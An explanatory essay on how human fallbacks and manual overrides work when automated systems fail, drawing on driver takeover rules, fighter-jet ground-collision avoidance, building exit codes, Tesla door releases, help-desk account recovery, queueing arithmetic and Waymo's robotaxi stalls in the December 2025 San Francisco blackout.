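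Most participants wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferred budget was about 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, or 8.7 seconds for someone who takes three seconds to respond. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average error in matching participants' preferences was 13 percent lower with this rule than with a fixed seven seconds, but the margins came from those same preferences and nobody has yet driven with the rule. Oddly, the rule would give a driver with a predicted time of 3 seconds a total of 9.35 seconds, but a slower driver, at 3.5 seconds, only 8.8.

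A longer warning is not always better, because drivers may take one that comes much too early for a false alarm and ignore it. The studies in the review recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds, though older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

What a driver was doing before the takeover also matters. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), another simulator study, found that drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, while spare mental capacity did more to help them drive well. A driver absorbed in difficult work might therefore take the wheel quickly but drive badly.

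### The ten-second transition demand

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes the driver's time budget for taking over a legal requirement. It sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

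When the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over, which is called a "transition demand". It must make the signal more insistent within four seconds, and it must immediately switch off any film or other entertainment on the car's own screens. Meanwhile it keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on the hazard lights and stops the car, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder, or otherwise in its own lane.

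Such a manoeuvre ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. This is the car's safe holding state, although some risk remains.

The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it starts to stop. At a constant 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in that time. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 19 seconds and 524 metres in advance. At 60 km/h, the limit in the original version of the regulation, about 200 metres would be enough.

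No system can guarantee the driver ten seconds to take over when a load falls off the truck in front. For unplanned events, the regulation requires the system to issue a transition demand as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure of the system or the car, the system may begin stopping the car immediately. The driver can always take over, but the regulation doesn't rely on the driver to prevent a crash that is two seconds away.

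It also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is able to respond, so that it can discover a sleeping driver before the driver has to take over. The car must look for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the previous 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand.

### When the budget doesn't balance

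Training, better alarms and longer office hours can help people respond faster, but sometimes not fast enough. An operator then has four options: have a person review the decision before it takes effect, give the affected person an override, put the system in a safe holding state, or install an automatic backup and leave the remedy to people afterwards.

Review in advance works well for decisions that take effect on a known date, such as payroll deductions, which a clerk can check before payday. But the clerk has to check the correct deductions too. If one deduction in a hundred is wrong and each check costs $10, the employer spends $1,000 for each error it prevents, even if the clerk never makes a mistake. Advance review fails when waiting does harm, as it would for an urgent payment. It also misses failures that don't involve a decision, such as a payroll program crashing and paying nobody,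 because there is no proposed deduction for the clerk to check.

When the affected person can override a system themselves, they don't lose time reaching someone else. The wearer of a failed insulin pump can disconnect it and inject insulin from a pen, and someone trapped behind a locked exit can use a door release. This requires training and spare equipment, and people may use the override by mistake or misuse it. It doesn't work for someone who is asleep, unconscious or too young to understand the problem. It also doesn't suit every kind of decision. An employer won't let workers set their own wages, for example.

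The driver of an automated car also has an override, but relying on it can be unfair to the driver. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that effective human oversight is sometimes impossible, and that a poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A driver who gets two seconds' notice is in that position. The manufacturer could point out that the driver was able to brake, but the driver had almost no chance of understanding why braking was necessary.

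A safe holding state lengthens the time before a failure does harm. A stopped train can wait for an engineer, and a claimant who keeps receiving a benefit can wait for a caseworker. Meanwhile, the operator must interrupt service or spend money that it may not recover. Holding states can also run out, as the batteries in Stanford's door readers do during a long power cut.

Stopping is often the obvious holding state, but it is safe only in some circumstances. A car that stops in a motorway lane is no longer moving without a driver, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. Even if its passengers are safe, a stopped car may endanger other people, as when a stalled robotaxi blocks an ambulance. A plane can't stop in the air. Stopping an insulin pump protects a wearer whose blood sugar is too low, but makes high blood sugar worse.

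The right default can also differ between people whose devices fail in the same way. Most people with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and pumps generally hold only the fast-acting kind, so these people have little in reserve when delivery stops. Someone with type 2 diabetes often still makes some insulin and may have longer to fix the problem. A single alarm delay for both groups would have to be short enough for people with type 1.

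With wages, the difference depends mostly on the worker's savings. Suppose software flags a $1,000 payment as an error, with a 10 percent chance that the software is wrong and the worker is owed the money. If the employer pays while it investigates and the worker wasn't owed the money, it can usually recover the overpayment later, so it loses $100 on average. If it stops the payment and the software was wrong, a worker with savings suffers $50 of inconvenience, but one who misses the rent as a result loses $2,000.

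| Default during the review | Worker with savings | Worker without savings | Average, if one worker in five has no savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the payment | $5 | $200 | $44 |
| Keep paying | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Ask, and keep paying only those without savings | $5 | $90 | $22 |

The figures are expected losses for the worker and the employer combined. An employer that looked only at the average would stop every flagged payment, and workers without savings would bear most of the loss. Asking workers whether they can wait halves the average loss, if they answer honestly and asking costs little. If the employer can't ask, or the law forbids stopping the payment, it needs a single default, and the average is a poor guide to how much that default could hurt any one person.

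### Automatic backups

The White House's *Blueprint* promises a human fallback without exceptions. Fighter aircraft are a good test of whether a person should always be the fallback, because some of their automatic systems are there to step in when the pilot is too slow.

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented, or unconscious after a hard turn. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, ground collisions account for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16. The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The software compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and continually calculates the time to impact. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

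The developers set that moment by studying how pilots behave. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that test pilots flew at the ground from many angles and didn't like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Intervening earlier would have interfered with their flying, so the team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. This gives the pilot the first chance to pull up.

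Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. One was a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to level the aircraft, and the student came round in time to help pull it up. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel's F-16s would soon have the system too. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business again put the total saved at 13 or more pilots and 12 aircraft.

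All of these figures come from organisations that developed or sell the system. Counting a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and a list of saves doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such deaths, but 12 saves can't confirm that figure without a count of the failures. The Arizona case is still strong evidence that a person should not always be the fallback, because the pilot was unconscious and nobody on the ground could have understood the problem and taken control in under a second.

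The developers had to limit what the backup could do to make it safe. Its most important requirement, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction*, is to "Do No Harm". If the software can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it turns itself off, because it might otherwise pull the plane into the ground. The backup may therefore be unavailable when faulty instruments have confused the pilot as well.

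*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the designers gave preventing unnecessary warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. If the system keeps taking control when the aircraft is in no danger, the pilot has a good reason to switch it off. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft, and that the pilot must be able to intervene. Pilots at first resisted the system, but a member of the test community quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* described "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction. The US Navy is going to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

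Civil aircraft have begun to use a much more capable backup called Autoland. Because a plane can't stop in the air, Autoland takes it to a runway and lands it. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) relays a report that the system activated itself over Colorado after pilots reported losing cabin pressure, then landed the plane. One landing shows that Autoland can work in a real emergency, but not that the pilots couldn't have landed the plane themselves.

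Automation can also make people worse at taking over. In November 2026, a US safety committee for general aviation warned that relying too much on autopilot and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal collisions with the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). An autopilot flies for much of the trip, whereas Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds in an emergency. A last-moment backup therefore probably erodes pilots' skills less, although it might encourage some pilots to take more risks.

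Auto GCAS has an unusually simple job because pulling up is nearly always right when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, regardless of who is flying it or why. Few decisions about wages or benefits are that simple, and deciding faster doesn't help if a program can't work out what a worker is owed. But an automatic backup doesn't need to settle the case if it can prevent the urgent harm. If a payroll program crashes the night before payday, a separate system could pay everyone the same amount as last month. A clerk could then correct the differences over the following week, starting with anyone who was underpaid.

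## Manual override of doors, vehicles and accounts

A manual override has to still work when the system fails, and the person who needs it has to be able to find it. Building doors are a good place to start because engineers and lawmakers have worked on them for more than a century.

### How a card-operated door works

The reader beside the door picks up a number from a card or fob and sends it to a control panel, usually in a locked cupboard nearby. The panel looks up the number in a stored list of who may open which doors, and when. If it finds a match, it switches the current to an electric lock for a few seconds, and the lock opens. A central server, often in another building, updates the panel's list over the network.

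Each part fails differently. The table describes a typical system, but some cheaper ones check every card with the server and admit no one when the network is down.

| What fails | What happens at the door | What lets a person in |
|---|---|---|
| One card or fob | It stays shut for the owner and opens for everyone else | Someone who can confirm who the owner is |
| The reader | It stays shut for every card | A key, or another entrance |
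| The network or server | Existing cards still work, but nobody can add or cancel one | A key, for anyone with a new card |
| The stored list | It stays shut for some or all of the people entitled to enter | A key, until staff correct the list |
| The control panel | It stays shut for every card | A key |
| The power, once any batteries run out | It locks or unlocks, depending on the type of lock | A key, if it locks |

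A fail-safe lock needs current to stay locked, so it unlocks when the power fails. The usual example is a magnetic lock, in which an electromagnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door. A fail-secure lock needs current to unlock, so it stays locked without power. Many office doors use a fail-secure electric strike, a metal catch in the frame that holds the latch until a current frees it.

These terms apply only to the side from which people enter. The choice between them depends on whether it would be worse for a stranger to get in or for an authorized person to be locked out. A server room usually gets a fail-secure lock. A stairwell door often gets a fail-safe lock, because people who meet smoke on the way down may need to leave the stairs on another floor. This door must also hold back fire, so the lock has to release the handle while keeping the door latched.

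### Getting out without a key

Whichever lock a building uses, people inside must normally be able to leave. On an ordinary fail-secure door, the inside handle pulls back the latch without electricity. The US workplace safety regulation 29 CFR 1910.36(d) requires that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. It also forbids any device on the door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. Section 1010.2 of the International Building Code, a model code that most US states have adopted in some form, has a similar rule for buildings in general.

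Magnetic locks need extra rules because they have no latch for a handle to release. In the 2021 edition of the code, section 1010.2.12 covers doors that unlock when a sensor detects someone approaching from inside. The sensor might miss the person, so there must also be a button marked "push to exit" within five feet of the door. The button must cut the current to the lock directly, and the door must then stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. Wiring the button through the control panel would be cheaper, but the button would then fail if the panel crashed. The door must also unlock if the sensor or the lock loses power.

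Some building owners have a reason to slow people leaving, such as shopkeepers who want to catch thieves. Section 1010.2.13 of the code allows certain buildings to delay an exit by 15 seconds after someone pushes on the door, or 30 if the local authority approves. The door must open without delay if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails, so that people don't have to wait when there may be a fire.

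The Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire, which killed 146 people in New York in March 1911, illustrates why these codes don't rely on a person with a key. One stairway door was locked, and the foreman who had the key had already escaped by another route. A person who is supposed to unlock an exit faces the same danger as the people behind it, and may sensibly leave.

The workplace regulation allows locked exits in prisons and psychiatric institutions only if supervisors are continuously on duty and the employer has a plan to get people out in an emergency, so a phone number for the person with the key would not be enough even there.

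### The building manager's key

In the White House example, a building manager opens a door for people trying to get in when the card system fails. Entry can usually wait longer than escape, and a person with a key can be a good fallback. But the manager is "immediately available" only if they are nearby, have the right key and will open the door for someone whose card doesn't work.

A manager who works nine to five on weekdays is in the building for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Suppose she takes five minutes to reach a failed door from her office and 40 minutes from home. If failures are spread evenly over the week, the average wait is about 32 minutes, even if she always answers her phone. In an office that everyone leaves at five, the average will be closer to five minutes because few people try the doors at night. In a block of flats, it may be longer than 32 minutes because residents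 come home after she has left.

The North Carolina advisor had no key to the suite, and the New York apartment complex had no keys at all. A useful entry plan therefore has to state who holds a working key at each hour, including holidays, and how long that person takes to arrive. Many American fire departments use a key box on the outside wall, which firefighters open with their own key instead of waiting for a manager or breaking down the door. But a thief who obtains the fire department's key may be able to enter every building in the district that has such a box.

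The White House text gives a better example of immediate help. At airports, a person supervises the automated identity checks and can deal with a misidentification. That officer is already at the gate, can compare the traveller with the passport, and has the authority to let the traveller through. A manager at home has the authority but is not on site and cannot check the person against their documents.

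### Facebook's locked buildings

Press reports said failed badges kept Facebook's engineers out of its buildings during the October 2021 outage. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, published its account, *More details about the October 4 outage*, the next day. It confirms that physical access was slow but does not mention badges.

According to Janardhan, a command that engineers issued during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. A bug had stopped a checking program from blocking the command. The servers that other computers use to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own addresses. The engineers lost their usual remote access, the separate emergency network and many of their diagnostic tools.

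The company had to send people to the data centres in person. Security procedures took extra time because the buildings were hard to enter by design and the equipment inside was hard to modify, even for someone standing next to it. The outage lasted about six hours. Janardhan thought better protection on every other day justified the delay. That may well be right for Facebook, but the delay also harmed millions of people who used its services to talk or do business.

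The two accounts are compatible, since a badge failure could have added to the delays Janardhan describes. Either way, the emergency network was less independent than its name suggested. Facebook had regularly taken parts of its system offline to practise for large failures, but Janardhan acknowledged that it had never simulated the loss of the whole network between its data centres. Such a drill might have shown that the emergency network would fail too, and how long engineers would need to get inside.

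### Electronic car doors

A car door with a mechanical override can still trap people who don't know where the override is. In many recent cars, pressing a button on the door signals a small motor to release the latch. If a crash cuts the power, the button doesn't work, and the occupant has to use the separate mechanical override.

In the 2022 Tesla Model 3, each front door has a mechanical release lever in front of the window switches that the occupant pulls up. The lever has no label in the owner's manual's illustration, and the back doors have no mechanical release, according to the *ODI Resume* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The manual tells owners to use the lever only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. Owners who follow this advice won't practice using the lever, so they may have to try it for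 the first time in an emergency such as a car fire.

*Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) describes a head-on collision in which one such car lost power and caught fire. Its owner, Kevin Clouse, couldn't find the manual release and had to climb into the back and out through a rear window. Someone with a broken leg, or a child in a car seat, could not have climbed out that way.

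In December 2025, Bloomberg News reported at least 15 deaths in crashes where Tesla doors could not be opened. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules After Deaths* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes a dozen incidents in which the car crashed and caught fire and occupants or rescuers could not open the doors. In several Tesla crashes, people survived the impact but died or were seriously injured in the fire.

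The figure of 15 doesn't show how many of those people would have lived with a better door. Some may have been unconscious or too badly hurt to move, although a working outside handle could still have helped a rescuer. The count could also be too low, since it includes only cases that reporters could find and document. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without the number of similar crashes in which people got out. But the count is strong evidence that the existing override has failed some people who had minutes or less to escape.

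Suppose, using invented numbers, that one serious crash in 20 cuts the power to a car's doors, and that half the occupants then fail to find the manual release in time. If each car had one occupant, one serious crash in 40 would leave someone trapped. A clearer release that nine people in ten could find in time would cut this to one in 200, even if the power failed just as often. Adding a label can therefore be worth more than improving the battery.

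NHTSA opened an investigation into Model Y door handles in September 2025 after parents reported that children had become trapped in the back seat when the car's 12-volt electrical system died. Parents need a separate way to open the door from outside, because a toddler can't be expected to operate an emergency release, and one that a toddler could operate might open the door on the motorway.

### What makes an override usable

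The panic bar on exit doors in theatres and schools solves most of these problems. It is a horizontal bar across the inside of the door that releases the latch when someone pushes it. The table compares it with the release in the Model 3 and the standard China has adopted for new cars.

| | Panic bar | 2022 Model 3 | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the failed part | Mechanical | Mechanical in front, none in the back | Mechanical release on every door except the tailgate |
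| Obvious | A bar across the door | A lever without a label | Visible handle with a permanent, high-contrast label |
| Reachable | At waist height | In front of the window switches | On the door or within 300 mm of its edge |
| Usable without training | Push, as in normal use | Different from the normal button | Opens by hand, without tools |
| Tested | Daily use and inspection | Owners discouraged from routine use | Power-off and crash tests |

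An advantage of a panic bar is that people use it the same way in an emergency as on any other day. Someone pushing in a crowd may even open it by accident, which is what the designers want in a fire. With a separate emergency lever, a frightened person has to abandon the control that normally works and search for another. A handle that combined the electronic and manual releases in one motion would let a person get out by continuing to pull. Tesla said in September 2025 that it was redesigning its handles this way, according to Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules*.

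A car door that opens every morning with the power on may still fail after a collision has bent the frame, so China's two tests cover different faults. The equivalent for a building is to turn off the power to a door at a quiet time and ask someone who has never used the override to get through it, rather than the engineer who installed the lock.

### What American regulators decided

In November 2025 NHTSA received two petitions about car doors. Clouse asked it to investigate the Model 3's emergency release as a defect, and a California engineer asked for a new federal standard requiring "a robust and obvious door egress system in all motor vehicles". In July 2026 the agency denied Clouse's petition and granted the engineer's.

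According to Electrek, a defect investigation could have led to a recall of existing Teslas within months, while a new standard would take years to write and would apply to every manufacturer, but probably only to future cars.

NHTSA denied the petition for an investigation for several reasons. Among about 179,000 cars, it had found one complaint that matched the petition, and it was about Clouse's own car. The front doors had a mechanical release, and the manual explained where it was. The existing safety standard for door locks, FMVSS 206, is mainly meant to stop people from being thrown out of a car in a crash, and it doesn't specify where an emergency release must be or how it must be labelled. The agency concluded that a defect was unlikely and that a new rule was the better way to deal with the issue.

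The point about FMVSS 206 is persuasive, since a car can't violate a requirement that doesn't exist. The complaint count is much weaker evidence. The release matters only when a car loses power with someone inside, so the number of complaints shouldn't be compared with all 179,000 cars. If one car in a thousand had crashed and lost power, only about 179 groups of occupants would have needed the release. The people who never found it are also the least likely to file a complaint. And the owner's manual is little help to a passenger in someone else's car.

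NHTSA accepted that a concealed or hard-to-find release could stop people from escaping a crash or fire. Its decision therefore leaves owners of existing cars with a risk that the agency considers serious enough to start work on a rule. The Model Y investigation was still open at the time of the decision. Electrek also listed a separate Model 3 investigation as open, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) identifies the inquiry that began in December 2025 as the review of Clouse's petition, which the agency has now closed.

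Granting a petition doesn't commit NHTSA to issuing a standard. The agency will first collect information and public comments. The engineer's petition proposed a start date of 1 January 2030, but Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety told Kovac that this date was unlikely, because the rule wasn't on the agency's 2026 agenda and some vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Bloomberg that he didn't expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030.

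Representative Robin Kelly of Illinois introduced the SAFE Exit Act in January 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Transportation two years to issue a final rule on manual door releases that work without power, and would require a way for first responders to get in, according to her office's *Rep. Robin Kelly Introduces SAFE Exit Act*. It moved to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Auto Safety Bill Targeting Electric Doors Advances in US House* (2026).

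In May the committee approved a door-latch provision as part of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. Consumer Reports welcomed the vote and expected Congress to include the bill in the next renewal of the surface transportation law, which happens about every five years. Neither chamber had passed the provision by 24 July.

*Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 18 November that campaigners want the House to abandon the version of the transportation bill that its transportation committee passed in May and start again after the midterm elections. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead that committee, has refused to start from scratch. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the door provision could easily be delayed until next year.

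### China's rule and the August recall

China has moved much faster. Its government began work on a mandatory standard, GB 48001-2026, in May 2025 and published it on 28 January 2026. The most important requirement of the standard, which news reports often call a ban on hidden door handles, is a mechanical release on every door except the tailgate in case the electronics fail. People must be able to open the door by hand after the airbags have deployed or the battery has caught fire.

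Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* reports that outside handles must withstand 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50 kg object, without breaking off, and must leave room for a hand to reach them. The label inside must measure at least 10 by 7 mm and be readable in the dark. Mechanical inside handles must survive a pull of 200 newtons, since a panicking person may pull far harder than necessary.

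The standard takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027. Li reports in China Daily that newly approved models must meet everything except the hand-space requirement from that date, and the full standard from 1 January 2028. Models that already had approval have until 1 January 2029. Gasgoo cites a 47 percent rise in accidents caused by faulty door handles in 2024, with hidden handles involved in 82 percent of those accidents. It doesn't give the number of accidents, so the rise could be a few cases or many.

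Cars already on the road need a separate remedy. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other manufacturers announced a recall of about 4.3 million vehicles in China, including 2.98 million Teslas. It was the country's largest car recall. According to Electrek, the Chinese regulator objected that the emergency release was hard to spot because it closely matched the colour of the trim around it. The regulator also said that the failure of the electric handles could "impede rescue efforts by those outside the vehicle" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

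The recall does not change the door mechanism. Tesla will add warning labels and update the software so that the windows drop automatically after a collision. The labels are a cheap and sensible improvement, and they work without power. The windows probably need at least a few seconds of electricity after the impact, so they may stay shut in the same crashes that disable the doors. If the windows do open, rescuers can reach an unconscious occupant, whom a label inside the car would not help.

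American owners have not received the same remedy. *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (Li and Park) reports that, on the day of the announcement, NHTSA said no manufacturer had notified it of plans for a similar recall in the United States. A label costs very little, and Tesla has already designed one for the same models, so the lack of an American standard is a poor reason to delay providing labels in the United States.

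### Letting the right person in

A manual override for exit is easier to design than one for entry, because almost everyone inside should be free to leave, while an entry override has to distinguish someone entitled to enter from an impostor. A mechanical handle on the outside of a car helps a rescuer after a crash, but it would also help a thief when the car is parked. One solution is to enable the override only in an emergency, for instance by unlocking the outside handles when the airbags deploy.

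Online accounts rarely have such a convenient signal. The login system cannot distinguish an employee who has lost her phone and forgotten her password from a criminal who has neither. Account recovery restores her access, and at many companies it ends with a call to a help desk. The agent can reset the password and register a new phone, so an impostor who convinces the agent can get into the account however strong the original password was.

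Criminals have exploited this in several large breaches. Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, sued its help-desk contractor Cognizant in 2025 over a 2023 breach. It alleged that agents had reset a caller's credentials without verifying the caller's identity, and put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputed responsibility. The British retailer Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in profit from an attack in 2025. Its chairman told members of Parliament that the intruders got in through impersonation involving a third party.

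Stricter checks keep out more impostors but also more employees. Suppose a help desk receives 10,000 requests a year from employees and 20 from impostors. With a lenient check, agents wrongly refuse 1 percent of the employees and accept half the impostors, which leaves 100 employees locked out and 10 accounts stolen. With a strict check, they refuse 5 percent of the employees and accept one impostor in 20, which leaves 500 employees locked out and one account stolen.

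The company can keep most of the strict check's benefit without stranding 500 people if it gives them a second route. They could show identification in person, or ask a manager who knows them to confirm the request by video. The second route will be slower, but only 5 percent of employees will need it. Without it, agents will come under pressure to make exceptions for callers who sound desperate, including good impostors.

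Several safeguards make the first check harder to fool:

- The agent calls back on a number that was on file before the request, instead of trusting the number or the voice of the caller.
- The system notifies the account's owner through every other channel it has, so that the owner can stop a reset she didn't request.
- A second employee has to approve resets for administrators, whose accounts can open many others.
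- A newly recovered account can't change payment details or export large amounts of data for the first day.

It is better to prepare for account recovery before anyone is locked out. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2025 digital identity guidelines, allows recovery through codes that the user saved earlier, codes sent to a registered address, trusted contacts, or a repeat of the original identity check. A user who keeps a spare security key at home may never need to prove their identity to support staff by phone. But people who share a phone, have moved house or have fled a violent partner may have lost every registered recovery method at once. They need a way to prove their identity again, preferably in person.

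Waiting periods are a good defence when a delay does the owner no harm, but a nurse who needs a patient's record at three in the morning can't wait a day for it. Many hospitals therefore have a "break the glass" procedure, which lets staff open a record after giving a reason. The software logs the access, and someone reviews it later. The review may catch a curious employee only after she has read the file, but the patient doesn't have to wait, and employees who know that a reviewer will see their names have a reason not to open files out of curiosity.

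Companies also keep emergency administrator accounts for when the normal login service fails. Microsoft advises its business customers to have at least two and to check them at least every 90 days. The passwords should be somewhere staff can reach without logging in, such as a safe, and the safe should not be behind a door whose lock depends on the same network.

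## How many people a fallback needs

A fallback also needs enough people, because a manager with a key can help only one person at a time. A small team can keep up on an ordinary day but fall hours behind when the system fails for many people at once.

### A quiet day

The wait depends on how often requests arrive, how long each one takes and how many staff are on duty. The load, a, is the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time, and it equals the average number of staff the requests keep busy. If one request arrives each minute on average and each takes two minutes, a is 2. Two staff would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and the team would have no spare capacity to clear the backlog after a busy spell.

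A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer, worked out how many more people a telephone exchange would need and published the result in 1917. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that all c members of staff are busy when a request arrives:

**P(wait) = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + W), where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)**

Each term is a weight for how often a given number of requests is in the system. The terms from 1 up to aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! cover the cases where at least one member of staff is free. W covers the cases where all of them are busy, with any number of requests waiting, including none. Each extra request in the queue multiplies the weight by a/c, and summing this infinite series gives the factor c/(c − a).

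With four staff and a load of 2, the terms for when someone is free add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 = 6.33, and W is 0.67 × 2 = 1.33. The chance of waiting is therefore 1.33 ÷ 7.67, or about 17 percent. The mean wait across all callers is P(wait) multiplied by the handling time and divided by c − a, which comes to 0.17 minutes, or about 10 seconds. Callers who have to wait do so for one minute on average.

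These four people are idle half the time, so a manager might cut the team to three. Then 44 percent of callers would wait, and the mean wait would rise to 53 seconds, which many organisations would still find acceptable.

### One bad hour

Suppose arrivals rise fivefold for an hour, to five a minute. Four staff who take two minutes per request can handle two a minute, so the backlog grows by three a minute and reaches 180. The next caller waits 90 minutes. When arrivals return to one a minute, the backlog shrinks by only one request a minute and takes three hours to clear, so the delays last four hours in total.

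The example optimistically keeps the handling time at two minutes. If unfamiliar problems took three minutes each, the backlog would reach 220 and the next caller would wait two and three-quarter hours.

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and that nobody gives up. In practice some people do give up, which shortens the queue but leaves them without help. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous. If independent requests arrive at an average of 60 an hour, nearly every hour will have between 45 and 75, and an hour with 300 will practically never happen. When one blackout causes all the requests, 300 in an hour is quite possible, and a manager could not have foreseen it from any number of quiet days.

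Even afterwards, the monthly average would barely show the bad hour. In the example, the 480 people who call during the surge and the recovery wait 45 minutes on average. Over a 30-day month with one such hour, the mean wait for all callers is only about 40 seconds.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. It had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it stays at the junction until someone answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution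 early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and the remote staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking the cars or returning them to depots.

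The filing gives neither the number of requests nor the response times. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the same hearing that the company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It is unclear how many were working that evening or how many other cities they were covering.

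Even on favourable assumptions, 70 people could have been too few. If all of them had been free to help San Francisco and each request took half a minute, they could have answered 140 requests a minute. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. If each car had sent more than one request every six minutes, the staff could not have kept up. A car driving through a blacked-out district could reach several dark traffic lights in that time, although it would not request help at every one.

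The best public measure of the backlog is the 1,593 "stoppage events" Waymo logged in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest by hand. This is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals, just under 4 percent of the total.

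SFCTA also states that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but only 829 operated in the area, so the figure is almost certainly the number of stops. The Voice of San Francisco also concluded that some cars had stopped more than once, based on a Waymo spokesperson's figure of just over 800 cars. Nobody has published how many different cars stalled.

The 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark lights, such as cars waiting in ordinary congestion, so the total overstates that problem. The 96 percent figure may make the stops sound more harmless than they were, because a car that eventually drove on could have blocked a junction for three minutes or for an hour, and the filing doesn't separate the two.

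### The hotline

Waymo also had a hotline for police, firefighters and paramedics, which should have let the most urgent cases skip the ordinary queue. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes.

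The city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing doesn't include the patient's outcome.

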